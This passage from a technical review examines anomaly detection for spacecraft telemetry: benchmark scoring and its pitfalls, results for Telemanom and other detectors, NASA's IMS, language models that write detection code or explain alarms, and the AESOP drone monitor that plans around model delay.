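where TP is the number of anomalies detected and FP the number of false alarms. The endless alarm leaves no normal time free, and its precision drops to zero. For an ordinary monitor the correction is small. If it detects 8 of 10 anomalies and raises 2 false alarms that cover 1% of the normal time, its precision is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79.

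The F0.5 score uses the corrected precision. Suppose one monitor finds 5 of 10 anomalies with no false alarms, and another finds all 10 but also raises 10 brief false alarms. Both have an F1 score of 0.67. The F0.5 score is 0.83 for the first monitor and 0.56 for the second, which matches the engineers' preference.

A monitor that flickers during an anomaly gets full marks so far, because repeated alarms for the same anomaly still count as one detection. The measure for the third priority, alarming precision, penalises them:

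alarming precision = detected anomalies / (detected anomalies + repeated alarms).

If a monitor detects 8 anomalies but raises 5 alarms for one of them, 4 of those alarms are repeats, and the monitor scores 8/(8 + 4), or 0.67. Engineers find such repeats nearly as annoying as false alarms.

For timing, Kotowski and colleagues surveyed engineers from several missions and drew a curve from their answers. Let L be the length of the anomaly and x the delay of the first alarm, which is negative if the alarm comes early. The score is

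- (1 + x/L)^e for an early alarm,
- 1 / (1 + (x/(L − x))^e) for a late one,

where e is about 2.72. Alarms that miss by more than L score zero. If another anomaly began less than L earlier, the time since then replaces L in the formula for early alarms. For a ten-hour anomaly with no recent predecessor, the curve gives these scores:

| First alarm | Timing score |
|---|---|
| 5 hours early | 0.15 |
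| 1 hour early | 0.75 |
| On time | 1.00 |
| 1 hour late | 0.997 |
| 5 hours late | 0.50 |
| 10 hours early or late | 0 |

The curve penalizes early alarms heavily because an operator who looks at the telemetry and finds nothing wrong will take the alarm for a false one and trust the next alarm less. If the labels are right, the curve does not penalize early warning of a breakdown. The anomaly starts when the signals first become abnormal, which may be long before anything breaks.

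### Few false alarms or few missed events

The benchmark's best-known detector is Telemanom, which Hundman and colleagues built at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A neural network forecasts the next 10 readings from the previous 250, and a second routine flags forecast errors large enough to count as anomalies. The original version trains a separate network for each channel. That could take months on one PC with this much data, so Kotowski and colleagues changed it to forecast all channels with one network.

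They also tested a "pruned" version, which ignores errors below a fixed minimum. They chose the minimum by looking at errors in the training data, a choice they call highly subjective. The table compares both versions with a simple detector that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the channel's average. Each cell gives precision, then recall, for anomalies and rare nominal events combined.

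| Channels monitored | Telemanom | Telemanom, pruned | Five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.148, 0.894 | 0.999, 0.424 | 0.288, 0.169 |
| Mission 1, all 58 | 0.007, 0.946 | 0.050, 0.870 | 0.002, 0.761 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.188, 0.986 | 0.978, 0.540 | 0.061, 1.000 |
| Mission 2, all 47 | 0.052, 0.992 | 0.058, 0.964 | 0.203, 0.972 |

On six Mission 1 channels, pruning removed almost all of Telemanom's false alarms, but the detector then missed more than half of the events. F0.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.79, a great improvement by the engineers' priorities. On all Mission 2 channels, the pruned version found nearly every event, but with up to 16 false alarms for each. The five-standard-deviation rule did better on those channels than either version of Telemanom.

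The recall of 0.424 also understates how well the pruned detector finds real anomalies. It found 25 of the 29 in the six channels, so most of the events it missed were planned ones, for which an operator would not want an alarm.

The high score on 11 Mission 2 channels is misleading in the opposite direction. Pruned Telemanom had a precision of 0.978 there, and a version of isolation forest did even better overall, with 0.951 precision and 0.940 recall, but neither found any of the four real anomalies in that test set. Their scores came entirely from planned events, which count as correct detections in the main results because no tested detector could distinguish them from anomalies.

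Kotowski and colleagues published a second set of results for anomalies alone, in which alarms on planned events do not affect a detector's score. Neither set therefore accounts for the burden these alarms place on operators. For future detectors, the team proposes measuring the share of known planned events that still trigger an alarm.

### More channels and more planned events

Adding channels increases false alarms faster than it increases detections. Suppose each channel causes one false alarm every 100 days, independently of the others. Six channels then cause one every 17 days, 58 channels cause one about every two days, and 1,000 channels cause ten a day. The number of real anomalies grows more slowly because most of them affect several channels at once. In the Mission 1 test data, going from 6 channels to 58 raises the number of anomalies only from 29 to 55.

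The channels also interfere with each other inside the detector. When Kotowski and colleagues trained pruned Telemanom on all Mission 1 channels but still scored it only on the original six, its precision fell from 0.999 to 0.043. Recall doubled to 0.848, so the larger network was more sensitive overall. Because the channels are closely connected, a disturbance in one can make the forecasts for many others wrong. Language models had similar trouble with many signals in ATSADBench, so both kinds of detector share this weakness.

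More channels can also help. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each related channel, on labelled anomalies from the same benchmark. On six Mission 1 channels, it found almost no anomalies (recall 0.01). On all the channels, it reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63. These figures are hard to compare with Telemanom's because the published accuracies for the trained networks do not fit the paper's event formula, which suggests that the scores count single readings. The improvement from more channels is still large, but it depended on years of labelled faults, which a new satellite does not have.

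Planned events are a separate problem, because a forecast based on past telemetry cannot account for a command that an operator is about to send. The German Aerospace Center's monitor therefore produced false detections during manoeuvres and maintenance. In the remedy that Helmsauer and colleagues describe, engineers mark a false detection as normal, and after a check the system includes it in the next retraining. This works only after enough similar cases have accumulated, so for rare events the team is developing a program that compares each new detection with earlier ones that engineers have marked.

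Besides the false alarms caused by planned events, the German system raised others because of the way it smoothed regular signals and because it treated counters like temperatures. The team fixed these two problems one type of signal at a time. Helmsauer and colleagues report that the system found all the relevant anomalies in the period they examined, but they give no counts.

### How benchmarks flatter detectors

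Many detectors have much better published scores than those on ESA-ADB, partly because of a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one reading in an anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. This is reasonable, since one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but it greatly raises the score.

Consider a detector that ignores the data and flags 1% of readings at random. Suppose that 2% of all readings are anomalous and that each anomaly lasts 500 readings. The chance of flagging at least one reading in an anomaly is

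1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993.

After point adjustment, recall is therefore 0.993. The detector gets credit for correctly flagging 1.99% of all readings, and its false alarms make up another 0.98%, so its precision is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.80. Without the adjustment, the F1 score would be 0.013.

Kim, Choi and colleagues criticised the rule in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), one of several papers that Kotowski and colleagues cite for the view that the rule is overoptimistic. ESA-ADB also gives credit for a partial overlap, but it does not multiply that credit by the anomaly's length. In a million readings, the random detector would find all or nearly all of the 40 anomalies but raise over 9,000 separate false alarms, so its event precision would be about 0.004.

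The choice of test data can inflate a detector's score just as much. ESA-ADB was designed to address four flaws that Wu and Keogh described in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed…* (2023). One is that many test sets contain anomalies that a single line of code can find, and ESA left a third mission out of the benchmark partly for this reason. Another is wrong labels, which penalise a detector for correct answers. A third is run-to-failure bias, where recordings end with the fault, so a detector can score well by flagging the end of each recording.

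The remaining flaw is an unrealistically high density of anomalies. In the NASA telemetry that Hundman and colleagues published, about 9% of the readings are anomalous, compared with 1.8% in Mission 1 and 0.6% in Mission 2. Alnegheimish and colleagues used the same telemetry as their spacecraft data when they tested language models. Increasing the density to 9% would raise the random detector's adjusted F1 score from 0.80 to 0.95. ATSADBench, with a density of 50%, has both this flaw and run-to-failure bias.

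### Fitting a detector on a satellite

A monitor on the ground can detect a fault only after the telemetry arrives, which may take hours for a distant spacecraft. A monitor on board could react at once, but it has to share a small computer that nobody can upgrade after launch. The typical CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, has a 200 MHz processor and 16 megabytes of working memory. ESA's experimental OPS-SAT was unusually well equipped, with one gigabyte of memory.

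Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, looked for a detector small enough for such a computer. They tried three methods on the six Mission 1 channels. One network forecast the signal, as Telemanom does, another classified each window directly as normal or anomalous, and a third classified the windows after the data had been converted to images. They then varied the number and size of each network's layers, testing over 50 versions per method, and picked one that balanced accuracy against computation.

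The forecasting method was the best both before and after shrinking:

| Method | Memory, before and after | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2,043 KB, 59 KB | 0.998, 0.999 | 0.723, 0.616 |
| Direct classification | 1,606 KB, 122 KB | 0.953, 0.911 | 0.369, 0.169 |
| Image classification | 8,193 KB, 1,024 KB | 0.502, 0.991 | 0.431, 0.323 |

The small forecasting network needs 0.4% of a CubeSat's memory and less than 1% of the arithmetic operations of the original, but its recall is 11 percentage points lower, a relative loss of about a seventh. The memory figures come from a software profiler, not from a run on a satellite. Goetze and colleagues also merge detections less than 60 seconds apart and allow some tolerance for early alarms, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the original benchmark's. Their results cover only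 six channels, which are easier to monitor than a larger set.

A language model is far too large for these computers. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is almost 900 times a CubeSat's memory and 14 times OPS-SAT's. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would still leave 3.5 gigabytes. With this hardware, the model would have to stay on the ground, where it can advise operators but cannot respond to a fault while the satellite is out of contact.

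Computing time and memory also matter on the ground. Kotowski and colleagues could run all their chosen detectors in real time on the smaller sets of channels, but one ran out of memory on the full sets of both missions. Nguyen and colleagues found that statistical detectors, which need no labelled faults, took much less computation than neural networks but detected anomalies less well overall.

### A learned monitor in the space station's control room

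NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), the program Iverson used on the Columbia data, shows how a learned monitor can come to be used in a control room. It treats the readings at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per sensor. During training, it groups nearby points from normal operation into boxes, each with a minimum and maximum for every sensor. In use, it reports the distance from the current point to the nearest box, or zero if the point is inside one.

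Each box is a set of limits for one way of operating. A pump, for example, might draw a high current at high speed and a low current at low speed. A high current at low speed would then be within each sensor's ordinary limits but outside every box. IMS also reports how much each sensor contributes to the distance, which meets the ESA engineers' demand for a monitor that identifies the affected channels.

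*Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring* describes how Iverson tested IMS for the space station by replaying two past faults. In 2002, one of the station's large gyroscopes began to vibrate, damaged a bearing and had to be shut down. Iverson trained IMS on a month of normal data from before the failure, with the same sensors and settings as in the control-room version. The IMS deviation score began to rise more than 14 hours before the gyroscope failed, mainly because of the vibration.

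The other fault was a bubble of ammonia gas that formed in a cooling loop in January 2007. Controllers noticed the symptoms on the morning of 9 January. IMS, trained on data from 185 earlier days, showed the first signs near the end of 2 January, and its score rose steadily as the bubble grew. Its score also spiked sharply on 6 January because of a planned change to the temperature settings, so even this favourable example included a false alarm in nine days of data.

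IMS was tested on new data from Shuttle launches. After the loss of Columbia, NASA fitted 132 vibration sensors to each Shuttle's wings, and engineers searched the sensor data for signs of impacts. On flight STS-115, the engineers marked 31 possible impacts, six of which they considered critical. IMS flagged 334 events, including 26 of the 31 and all six critical ones. Because it missed five possible impacts, Hundman and colleagues' later account, in which it missed nothing, slightly overstates its performance. Most of the extra events were vibrations of the whole vehicle, which the team later found a way to filter out automatically. IMS could be useful despite a precision of about 8% because it directed the attention of specialists who were going to search the data anyway.

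NASA put IMS through acceptance testing at mission control before using it for the station. *AMISS certified for ISS* describes this as mission control's first use of health monitoring learned from data. The version for the cooling system was certified in June 2009. According to Iverson and colleagues, it then ran continuously, and NASA regularly retrained it as the station gained new modules and a larger crew. NASA reported that engineers at Boeing asked for the software after a flight controller demonstrated it to them.

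IMS was advisory throughout. It plotted its deviation scores on the controllers' screens and issued an alert when a score was high. In their account of the station work, Iverson and colleagues name no fault that IMS detected before the controllers did and give no false-alarm rate. The evidence that IMS can detect faults comes mostly from replays, and its years of use in the control room show that controllers were willing to work with it.

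The same team accounted for planned changes when it monitored the fuelling of a Shuttle with liquid hydrogen. It divided fuelling into eight phases and trained separate models for each, 40 in all, on data from 30 earlier fuellings. A supervising program identified the current phase and switched to the right models, so that the start of a new phase did not look like a fault.

A new rocket has no such history. For the 2009 test flight of Ares I-X, the team trained IMS on data from similar Shuttle equipment. The systems it monitored had no failures, and the anomalies it reported were differences between the Shuttle and the new rocket. Setting the alarm threshold was also difficult, because the Shuttle equipment had hardly ever failed. The team had to add simulated faults to old Shuttle data to estimate how many real faults a given threshold would miss.

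## Language models that write the detector or explain the alarm

A language model can help with monitoring without judging the telemetry. It can write a conventional detector before monitoring begins, or help an operator interpret an alarm that another program raised. In either role, the model does not have to process every window of data, and it does not decide whether the alarm sounds.

### Detection rules in code

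A prompted model may give different answers to the same question. In *Argos*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran SigLLM ten times on one signal with three anomalies. No two runs flagged the same readings. Four runs caught part of one anomaly, and a majority vote over all ten would have caught none. Engineers cannot reproduce such an alarm to investigate it, and tests of the monitor are a less reliable guide to how it will behave next time.

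Gu and colleagues used the language model only to write detection rules before monitoring began. The model receives labelled data, describes a rule in words and then writes it in Python. For one signal, it wrote a rule that flags readings more than three standard deviations from the average. Another signal had lasting shifts, so the model wrote a rule that compares the average of a short recent stretch with that of a longer one and flags differences above 20%. The rules then run without the model. The same readings always give the same result, and an engineer can see the reason for it in the code.

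The model's first drafts of the rules were poor. On a public collection of 19 signals, 4.8% of them had syntax errors, and the rest had an average F1 score of 0.129, compared with 0.819 for the best neural network. Argos improves the drafts in a loop in which one copy of the model proposes rules, another repairs errors and a third checks accuracy on validation data. It also keeps the existing detector and trains the rules mainly on that detector's mistakes. With these additions, the average F1 score was 9.5% higher than the best competing method's on the same collection.

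That gain comes from the rules and the older detector combined. On 3 of the 19 signals, even the best rules did worse than the best existing model. Argos also needs labelled anomalies.

### A detector written in an hour

In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, David Berghaus uses a language model to write a detector without labels. The model edits one short Python program, starting from a simple rule that flags readings far from the average. A fixed test program scores each version, and the model can use all earlier edits and scores to plan the next edit. About 100 edits take an hour, and the search returns the best-scoring version.

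To produce the scores, Berghaus set aside the last 30% of each training series and inserted artificial anomalies, such as a frozen sensor, a cycle at the wrong speed, a single spike, or a stretch copied from elsewhere in the series. When there were many signals, a quarter of the anomalies affected all of them at once. This mix determines which anomalies the detector becomes good at finding, and Berghaus acknowledges that the detector may miss kinds that the mix represents poorly.

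Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best programs overall, one for single signals and one for many. The program for single signals works as follows:

1. It cuts the signal into overlapping windows of several lengths, from 24 to 300 readings if the series is long.
2. It subtracts each window's average and calculates how much energy the window has at each frequency. Slow changes have their energy at low frequencies and rapid ones at high frequencies.
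3. It reduces the window to 19 numbers. Eleven of them give the energy in separate frequency bands. The others include the overall strength of the variation and a measure that reacts when part of the window goes quiet.
4. It measures how far the 19 numbers are from those of windows in the training data.
5. It combines the results for the different window lengths, giving extra weight to extreme values, and produces a score for each reading.

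One of the 19 numbers is the entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the energy at frequency k. It is zero when a single frequency has all the energy and largest when the energy is spread evenly.

The distance in step 4 is

d = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where z lists the 19 numbers relative to their usual values and spread, and the matrix Σ describes how they normally vary together. Suppose there were only two numbers, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above normal, d is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, d is about 8.9, because numbers that normally rise together have moved apart.

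The program for many signals uses windows of 80 readings, measures the energy of each signal in six frequency bands, and puts the results in one list, which has 270 numbers for 45 signals. The distance increases when the usual relation between signals breaks, even if each signal is normal by itself.

Because the programs are short, an engineer can find weaknesses by reading them. Both subtract each window's average, so the level of a signal doesn't affect their scores. If a sensor starts reading ten degrees too high and stays there, only the windows that contain the jump will have an unusual score. The programs would therefore detect ATSADBench's constant offsets only at the start of each offset.

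The code also introduces a delay because it assigns each window's score to the middle of the window. The full score for a reading therefore depends on up to 150 later readings, or 75 seconds of data at ATSADBench's two readings a second. The program for many signals needs 40 later readings, or 20 seconds.

### Scores against specialised detectors

Berghaus tested the programs on two large benchmarks, TSB-AD and TAB. The table shows VUS-PR, a score that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and gives some credit for near misses. A perfect detector scores 1. The TSB-AD figures are averages of the published scores for 16 collections of data.

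| Detector | TSB-AD, one signal | TSB-AD, many signals | TAB, one signal | TAB, many signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Written by GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Written by MiniMax-2.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Time-RCD | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| K-means | not tested | not tested | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Time-RCD is a large neural network trained in advance to find anomalies in unfamiliar time series. K-means is a much older method that sorts data into clusters.

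In the main comparison on TSB-AD, the Opus programs came first on more collections than any other detector, but their average lead on single signals was small. Time-RCD was 0.03 behind on VUS-PR, and both had an average F1 score of 0.46. On TAB's single signals, k-means was ahead. The clearest success was on TAB's many-signal data, where the Opus program scored 0.50 and the best conventional detector scored 0.33.

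The programs also did worse on a measure that rewards marking the whole anomaly. On TAB's single signals, the Opus program scored 0.73 and the best detector 0.81. Berghaus explains that the program produces sharp peaks instead of covering the whole event. This would probably matter little to the engineers who advised on ESA's benchmark, because they ranked an anomaly's duration last among their priorities.

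Two of the TSB-AD collections are NASA telemetry from the Curiosity rover and the SMAP satellite. The Opus program had F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.53 on them, while the best published detectors in the comparison had 0.39 and 0.41. This is a substantial improvement, but the anomalies in the NASA data are unrealistically dense. The test program also used the labels to choose the threshold that maximized each detector's F1 score, whereas an operator has to set the threshold before the faults occur.

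The scores in the table differ widely depending on which model wrote the program. The GPT program scored slightly higher than the Opus program on TSB-AD's many-signal data and far lower on single signals. Berghaus ran each search only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. An operator without labelled real faults could judge a program only by artificial ones, and several programs that won their searches on artificial faults did poorly on real data.

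*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for spacecraft control, in which a language model proposes, runs and analyses experiments offline but never commands the vehicle. The paper warns that fast experimentation is dangerous without statistical discipline. The warning also applies to detectors, since if 100 versions are compared, part of the top score will usually be due to chance. An operator would need separate data to test the chosen version.

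The programs need little computing time and memory. The Opus program for single signals takes about 5 microseconds per reading on one processor core, or 2 milliseconds for a window of 400 readings, while SAGE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 80 seconds for a window of that size. The matrix Σ for the 58 monitored channels of ESA's Mission 1 would take up about 1 megabyte, which would fit in a CubeSat's 16 megabytes of memory. Berghaus did not try the programs on satellite hardware.

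Neither benchmark limits the number of false alarms per day, and no operator took part in the tests. The programs have no access to the record of commands, so the many-signal program would probably flag planned manoeuvres. Someone would still have to choose a threshold using months of normal telemetry and count the alarms it causes.

### Whether language training helps with the numbers

A model needs its training on text and code to write a detector, but that training may not help it recognise anomalies in numbers. In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) tested whether it does by comparing trained language models with untrained copies that had the same structure but random weights.

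The researchers expanded the readings from each moment into a list of numbers as long as the one the model uses to represent a word, rather than turning the readings into text. They passed a window of these lists through the model, then scored its output with isolation forest, which assumes that anomalies are easy to separate from other data. The data came from servers, a pumping system and two water systems.

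The next table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure like VUS-PR but without credit for near misses.

| Model | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The version with random weights has the higher average for all four models. Hermary and colleagues write that training helped Qwen on three of the four datasets, but their published averages show a gain only on the server data, from 0.38 to 0.51. Their statistical tests on a related measure found no conclusive difference between trained and random weights for Qwen or Mistral.

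Passing the data through a language model worked better than applying isolation forest directly, and random language models beat simpler random networks. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the models' structure, but it was modest. Anomaly Transformer, a detector that Hermary and colleagues trained on each dataset, averaged 0.47.

These results suggest that extensive training on text gives a model no general advantage in spotting anomalies in bare numbers. However, they cover small models from 2019 to 2024 and purely numerical input, so language training could still help when a model receives channel names, manuals or a list of commands. The knowledge a model gains from text is more likely to be useful for writing code or interpreting documents.

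### Explaining alarms on the Deep Space Network

Operators have many documents that a language model could use to explain an alarm. The Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, keeps an archive of discrepancy reports. An operator files one whenever something goes wrong, describing the problem and the corrective action. *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (Chou, Locke and Soldan, 2025) describes an assistant built from this archive during a 17-week student project at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

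In their system, neural networks reconstruct the antenna signals and flag readings with large errors. A separate learning program sorts the flagged readings by severity, using operator feedback and factors such as wind and rain. The language model, Mistral-7B, then drafts a discrepancy report that explains the anomaly and suggests what to do. The team trained it further on past reports, using each problem description as the prompt and the corrective action as the desired answer. The model ran on the laboratory's own servers, which kept the data confidential.

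The project showed that these parts can work together on a fixed set of past data. Chou and colleagues found that many of the flagged readings were false positives, and that a slightly lower threshold produced more of them. They give no precision or recall for the detectors and no score for the explanations. They also did not compare the model's explanations with engineers' diagnoses or test whether the explanations helped operators work better. They describe their results as preliminary and leave live data for future work.

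The archive may also be a poor source of explanations. Of the ten sample reports in the paper, four list no corrective action and five list only reacquiring the signal. A model trained on such reports can learn what operators usually do next, but not why the fault occurred. A better test would use old alarms whose causes engineers have since established, and count how often the model identifies the right cause.

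*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management* reports test results for a similar assistant, SpaceHMchat. Its language model starts separate detection programs at a user's request, and a further-trained version of the model identifies the type of fault. The team built a ground test rig that reproduces a satellite's power system and injected 17 types of fault into it. SpaceHMchat located faults with over 90% precision.

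This is much stronger evidence than the Deep Space Network project offers, although the team chose the faults itself. The success rate of over 99% for anomaly detection measures how often the language model started the right program, whether or not that program then found the anomaly. The designers ruled out a fully autonomous system because humans must keep control of the spacecraft and responsibility for it.

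An assistant that sorts alarms could save operators more time than one that only explains them, but it can also hide a real fault. If an assistant for the satellite with 31,500 false alarms and eight real anomalies a year discarded 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, operators would still get about four false alarms a day and would miss a real anomaly every two or three years. Ranking the alarms without discarding any would avoid some of that risk, if someone eventually looked at the low-ranked ones.

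### A wrong explanation of a true alarm

A wrong explanation can make a correct alarm useless. This happened in June 1998 with SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, though no language model was involved (*SOHO Mission Interruption*, NASA/ESA, 1998).

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. Gyro A controlled the roll in the spacecraft's emergency mode, and Gyro B triggered that mode if the roll was too fast. On the evening of 24 June, Gyro B raised a false alarm because an error in a command sequence had left it on the wrong setting, which made the roll seem 20 times faster than it was. The operators corrected the setting but did not notice that another command sequence had stopped Gyro A to reduce wear and had not enabled its automatic restart.

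During the recovery, the control system relied on Gyro A and fired thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist. This made the spacecraft actually roll, and Gyro B correctly triggered a second alarm about three hours after the first. The operators saw that the two gyroscopes disagreed, quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off. The roll then increased until the spacecraft lost control of its orientation, and contact ended about two hours after the second alarm.

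According to NASA/ESA, the operators could have prevented the loss at any time during the five-hour emergency by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. The emergency mode was designed to give them at least 48 hours. Engineers later recovered the spacecraft.

A language model could make the same mistake. If it had searched recent reports to explain the second alarm, it would have found that Gyro B had raised a false alarm the same evening. "Gyro B is faulty" would have been a plausible and well-documented answer. The explanation would have been far more useful if it had also listed the evidence against that answer or suggested a quick test, such as checking the state of Gyro A.

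Experiments on people suggest that operators would not reliably notice a wrong explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

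*Don’t be Fooled* (2024) reports that, in a study of 160 people, wrong explanations accompanying correct AI advice led people to adopt flawed reasoning, which still affected them after the AI's help had ended. An operator given a wrong explanation could therefore respond correctly to one alarm but learn flawed reasoning that they apply to later ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people overruled it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. None of these three studies tested spacecraft operators, who know their systems well and can check an explanation against the telemetry.

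Explaining an alarm does not require a language model. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes a neural network that monitors reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. A short summary of the network's internal activity indicates the type and origin of an anomaly and takes little extra computation. The summary is less informative than a written report and can also be wrong, but it comes from the calculation that raised the alarm. A language model that receives only the alarm and some old reports may give a reason unrelated to what the detector found.

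## A drone monitor designed around the model's delay

Some dangers do not show up in telemetry. For example, the roof where a delivery drone is about to land may be on fire even though the drone has healthy motors, a full battery and the roof's exact position. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, call these semantic failures, because the danger depends on what the scene means for the drone's task. A language model may recognise such a danger without any training on it, but it can take many seconds to answer, and a drone in flight cannot always wait that long.

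The drone monitor AESOP divides the work between two models. A small model compares each observation with past normal ones and raises an alarm if it looks new. A large model then decides whether the observation signals danger and, if so, which escape route to take. While the large model is deciding, the flight controller keeps several escape routes open. AESOP acts on its own alarms without consulting a person, so a wrong answer changes the drone's flight.

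### Comparing a scene with past flights

The small model is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On the drone, an object detector describes the camera image in words, such as "a drone on the red box", and the embedding model converts the description into an embedding. Before the flight, Sinha and colleagues do the same with observations from normal flights and store the results.

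Let e be the embedding of the current observation and e₁, …, e_N the stored ones. The anomaly score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is −0.97 if the closest stored observation has a similarity of 0.97, and −0.70 if its similarity is only 0.70, so a higher score means a less familiar scene. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest observations instead of one.

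The threshold τ comes from scoring each stored observation against all the others. It is the smallest value that is at least as high as a chosen share α of these scores, and the monitor flags any observation that scores above it. With α = 0.95 and 1,000 stored observations, τ is the 950th-lowest score.

This check can run nearly 20 times a second on a small computer built for drones and robots. Describing the image took 0.025 seconds and embedding the description took 0.028. GPT-4 with written reasoning, queried over the internet, took 18.9 seconds on average, about 357 times as long as both steps together.

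The small model was also more accurate at spotting unfamiliar scenes. On invented scenarios for an air taxi, an embedding model with 110 million parameters classified 93% of observations correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with written reasoning. The comparison favours the embedding model because it had a store of normal observations, which Sinha and colleagues say would not have fitted into GPT-4's prompt. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so the result may not hold for them.

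### Deciding whether the anomaly is dangerous

A new object is often harmless. When the small model raises an alarm, the large one receives the description of the scene, the drone's task and a list of possible escapes. It answers either that the drone should continue or that it should take one of the escapes. Sinha and colleagues tested this step on air-taxi anomalies, some dangerous and some harmless:

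| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.97 | 0.54 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, written reasoning | 0.82 | 0.28 | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 0.65 | 0.06 | not given |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.10 | 18.9 s |

Here the true-positive rate is the share of dangerous anomalies for which the model chose to divert, and the false-positive rate is the same share for harmless anomalies. The delays come from a separate test on the drone's hardware.

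GPT-4 with written reasoning had the highest overall accuracy, at 90%, but was by far the slowest of the models timed. The test measured only whether the model diverted when it should, not how often it picked the right escape.

### Keeping the escape routes open

AESOP's controller uses model predictive control. It computes the best path for the next few seconds, carries out the first step, then computes the path again. This requires a dynamics model, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), which predicts the drone's next state xₜ₊₁ from its current state xₜ (its position, speed and so on) and the command uₜ.

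Along with the normal path, the controller plans a route to each available escape, such as a field or a car park. Let K be the longest time that the large model may take to answer, counted in time steps. Let uⁱ be the commands for escape route i, and u⁰ those for the normal path. The plans have to meet two conditions:

- uⁱₜ = u⁰ₜ for every escape route i, so the drone's next move on the normal path is also the first move of every escape route;
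- uⁱₜ₊ₖ = uʲₜ₊ₖ for any two escape routes i and j and every k from 0 to K, so the escape routes are identical until the answer is due and separate only afterwards.

After an alarm, the drone follows the part of the route that all the escapes share, so it can still reach whichever escape the model chooses within the time limit. The drone usually slows down during this time, because at full speed it would soon fly past some of the escapes.

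In one simulated flight, the controller planned four seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, and K was 1.5 seconds:

- **0 to 2.5 seconds.** The drone flies towards its landing site at about 2.5 metres a second. The controller keeps routes open to a grass field and a car park.
- **2.5 seconds.** The description of the scene now includes an unidentified flying object. The small model flags it within 0.053 seconds, and AESOP sends a query to the large model.
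- **2.5 to 3.8 seconds.** The drone descends and slows down along the shared part of the two routes.
- **3.8 seconds.** The answer arrives after 1.3 seconds, 0.2 seconds before the limit. The model judges the object a potential risk and chooses the field.
- **By 6.6 seconds.** The drone has to be in its landing region in the field, because the design allows at most 4.1 seconds from the alarm.

Sinha and colleagues then simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen escape every time. A planner that looked for an escape only after the model had answered succeeded in 15% of flights. Another planner, which kept escape routes open but did not allow for the delay, succeeded in 23%. In one example with this second planner, the drone had routes to two fields when the alarm sounded, but it flew on while the model was computing.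 By the time the model answered that the drone should land in a field, only a rooftop and a car park were within reach.

The comparison shows that a controller has to plan for the delay, but the 1.5-second limit was optimistic. Sinha and colleagues took it from another group's measurements of GPT-4 in a chat setting. Their own average for GPT-4 with written reasoning was more than 12 times as long, and longer than the four seconds the controller planned ahead. The simulated drone therefore could not have used the most accurate model unless its controller planned much further ahead.

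The flights with a real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was faster but less accurate, with K set to 4.3 seconds and the drone's speed kept below one metre a second. The drone had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, it landed on a blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding zone. When it encountered a keyboard, an object missing from the stored observations, it slowed down, the model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. The flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate an error rate.

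### What the theorem guarantees

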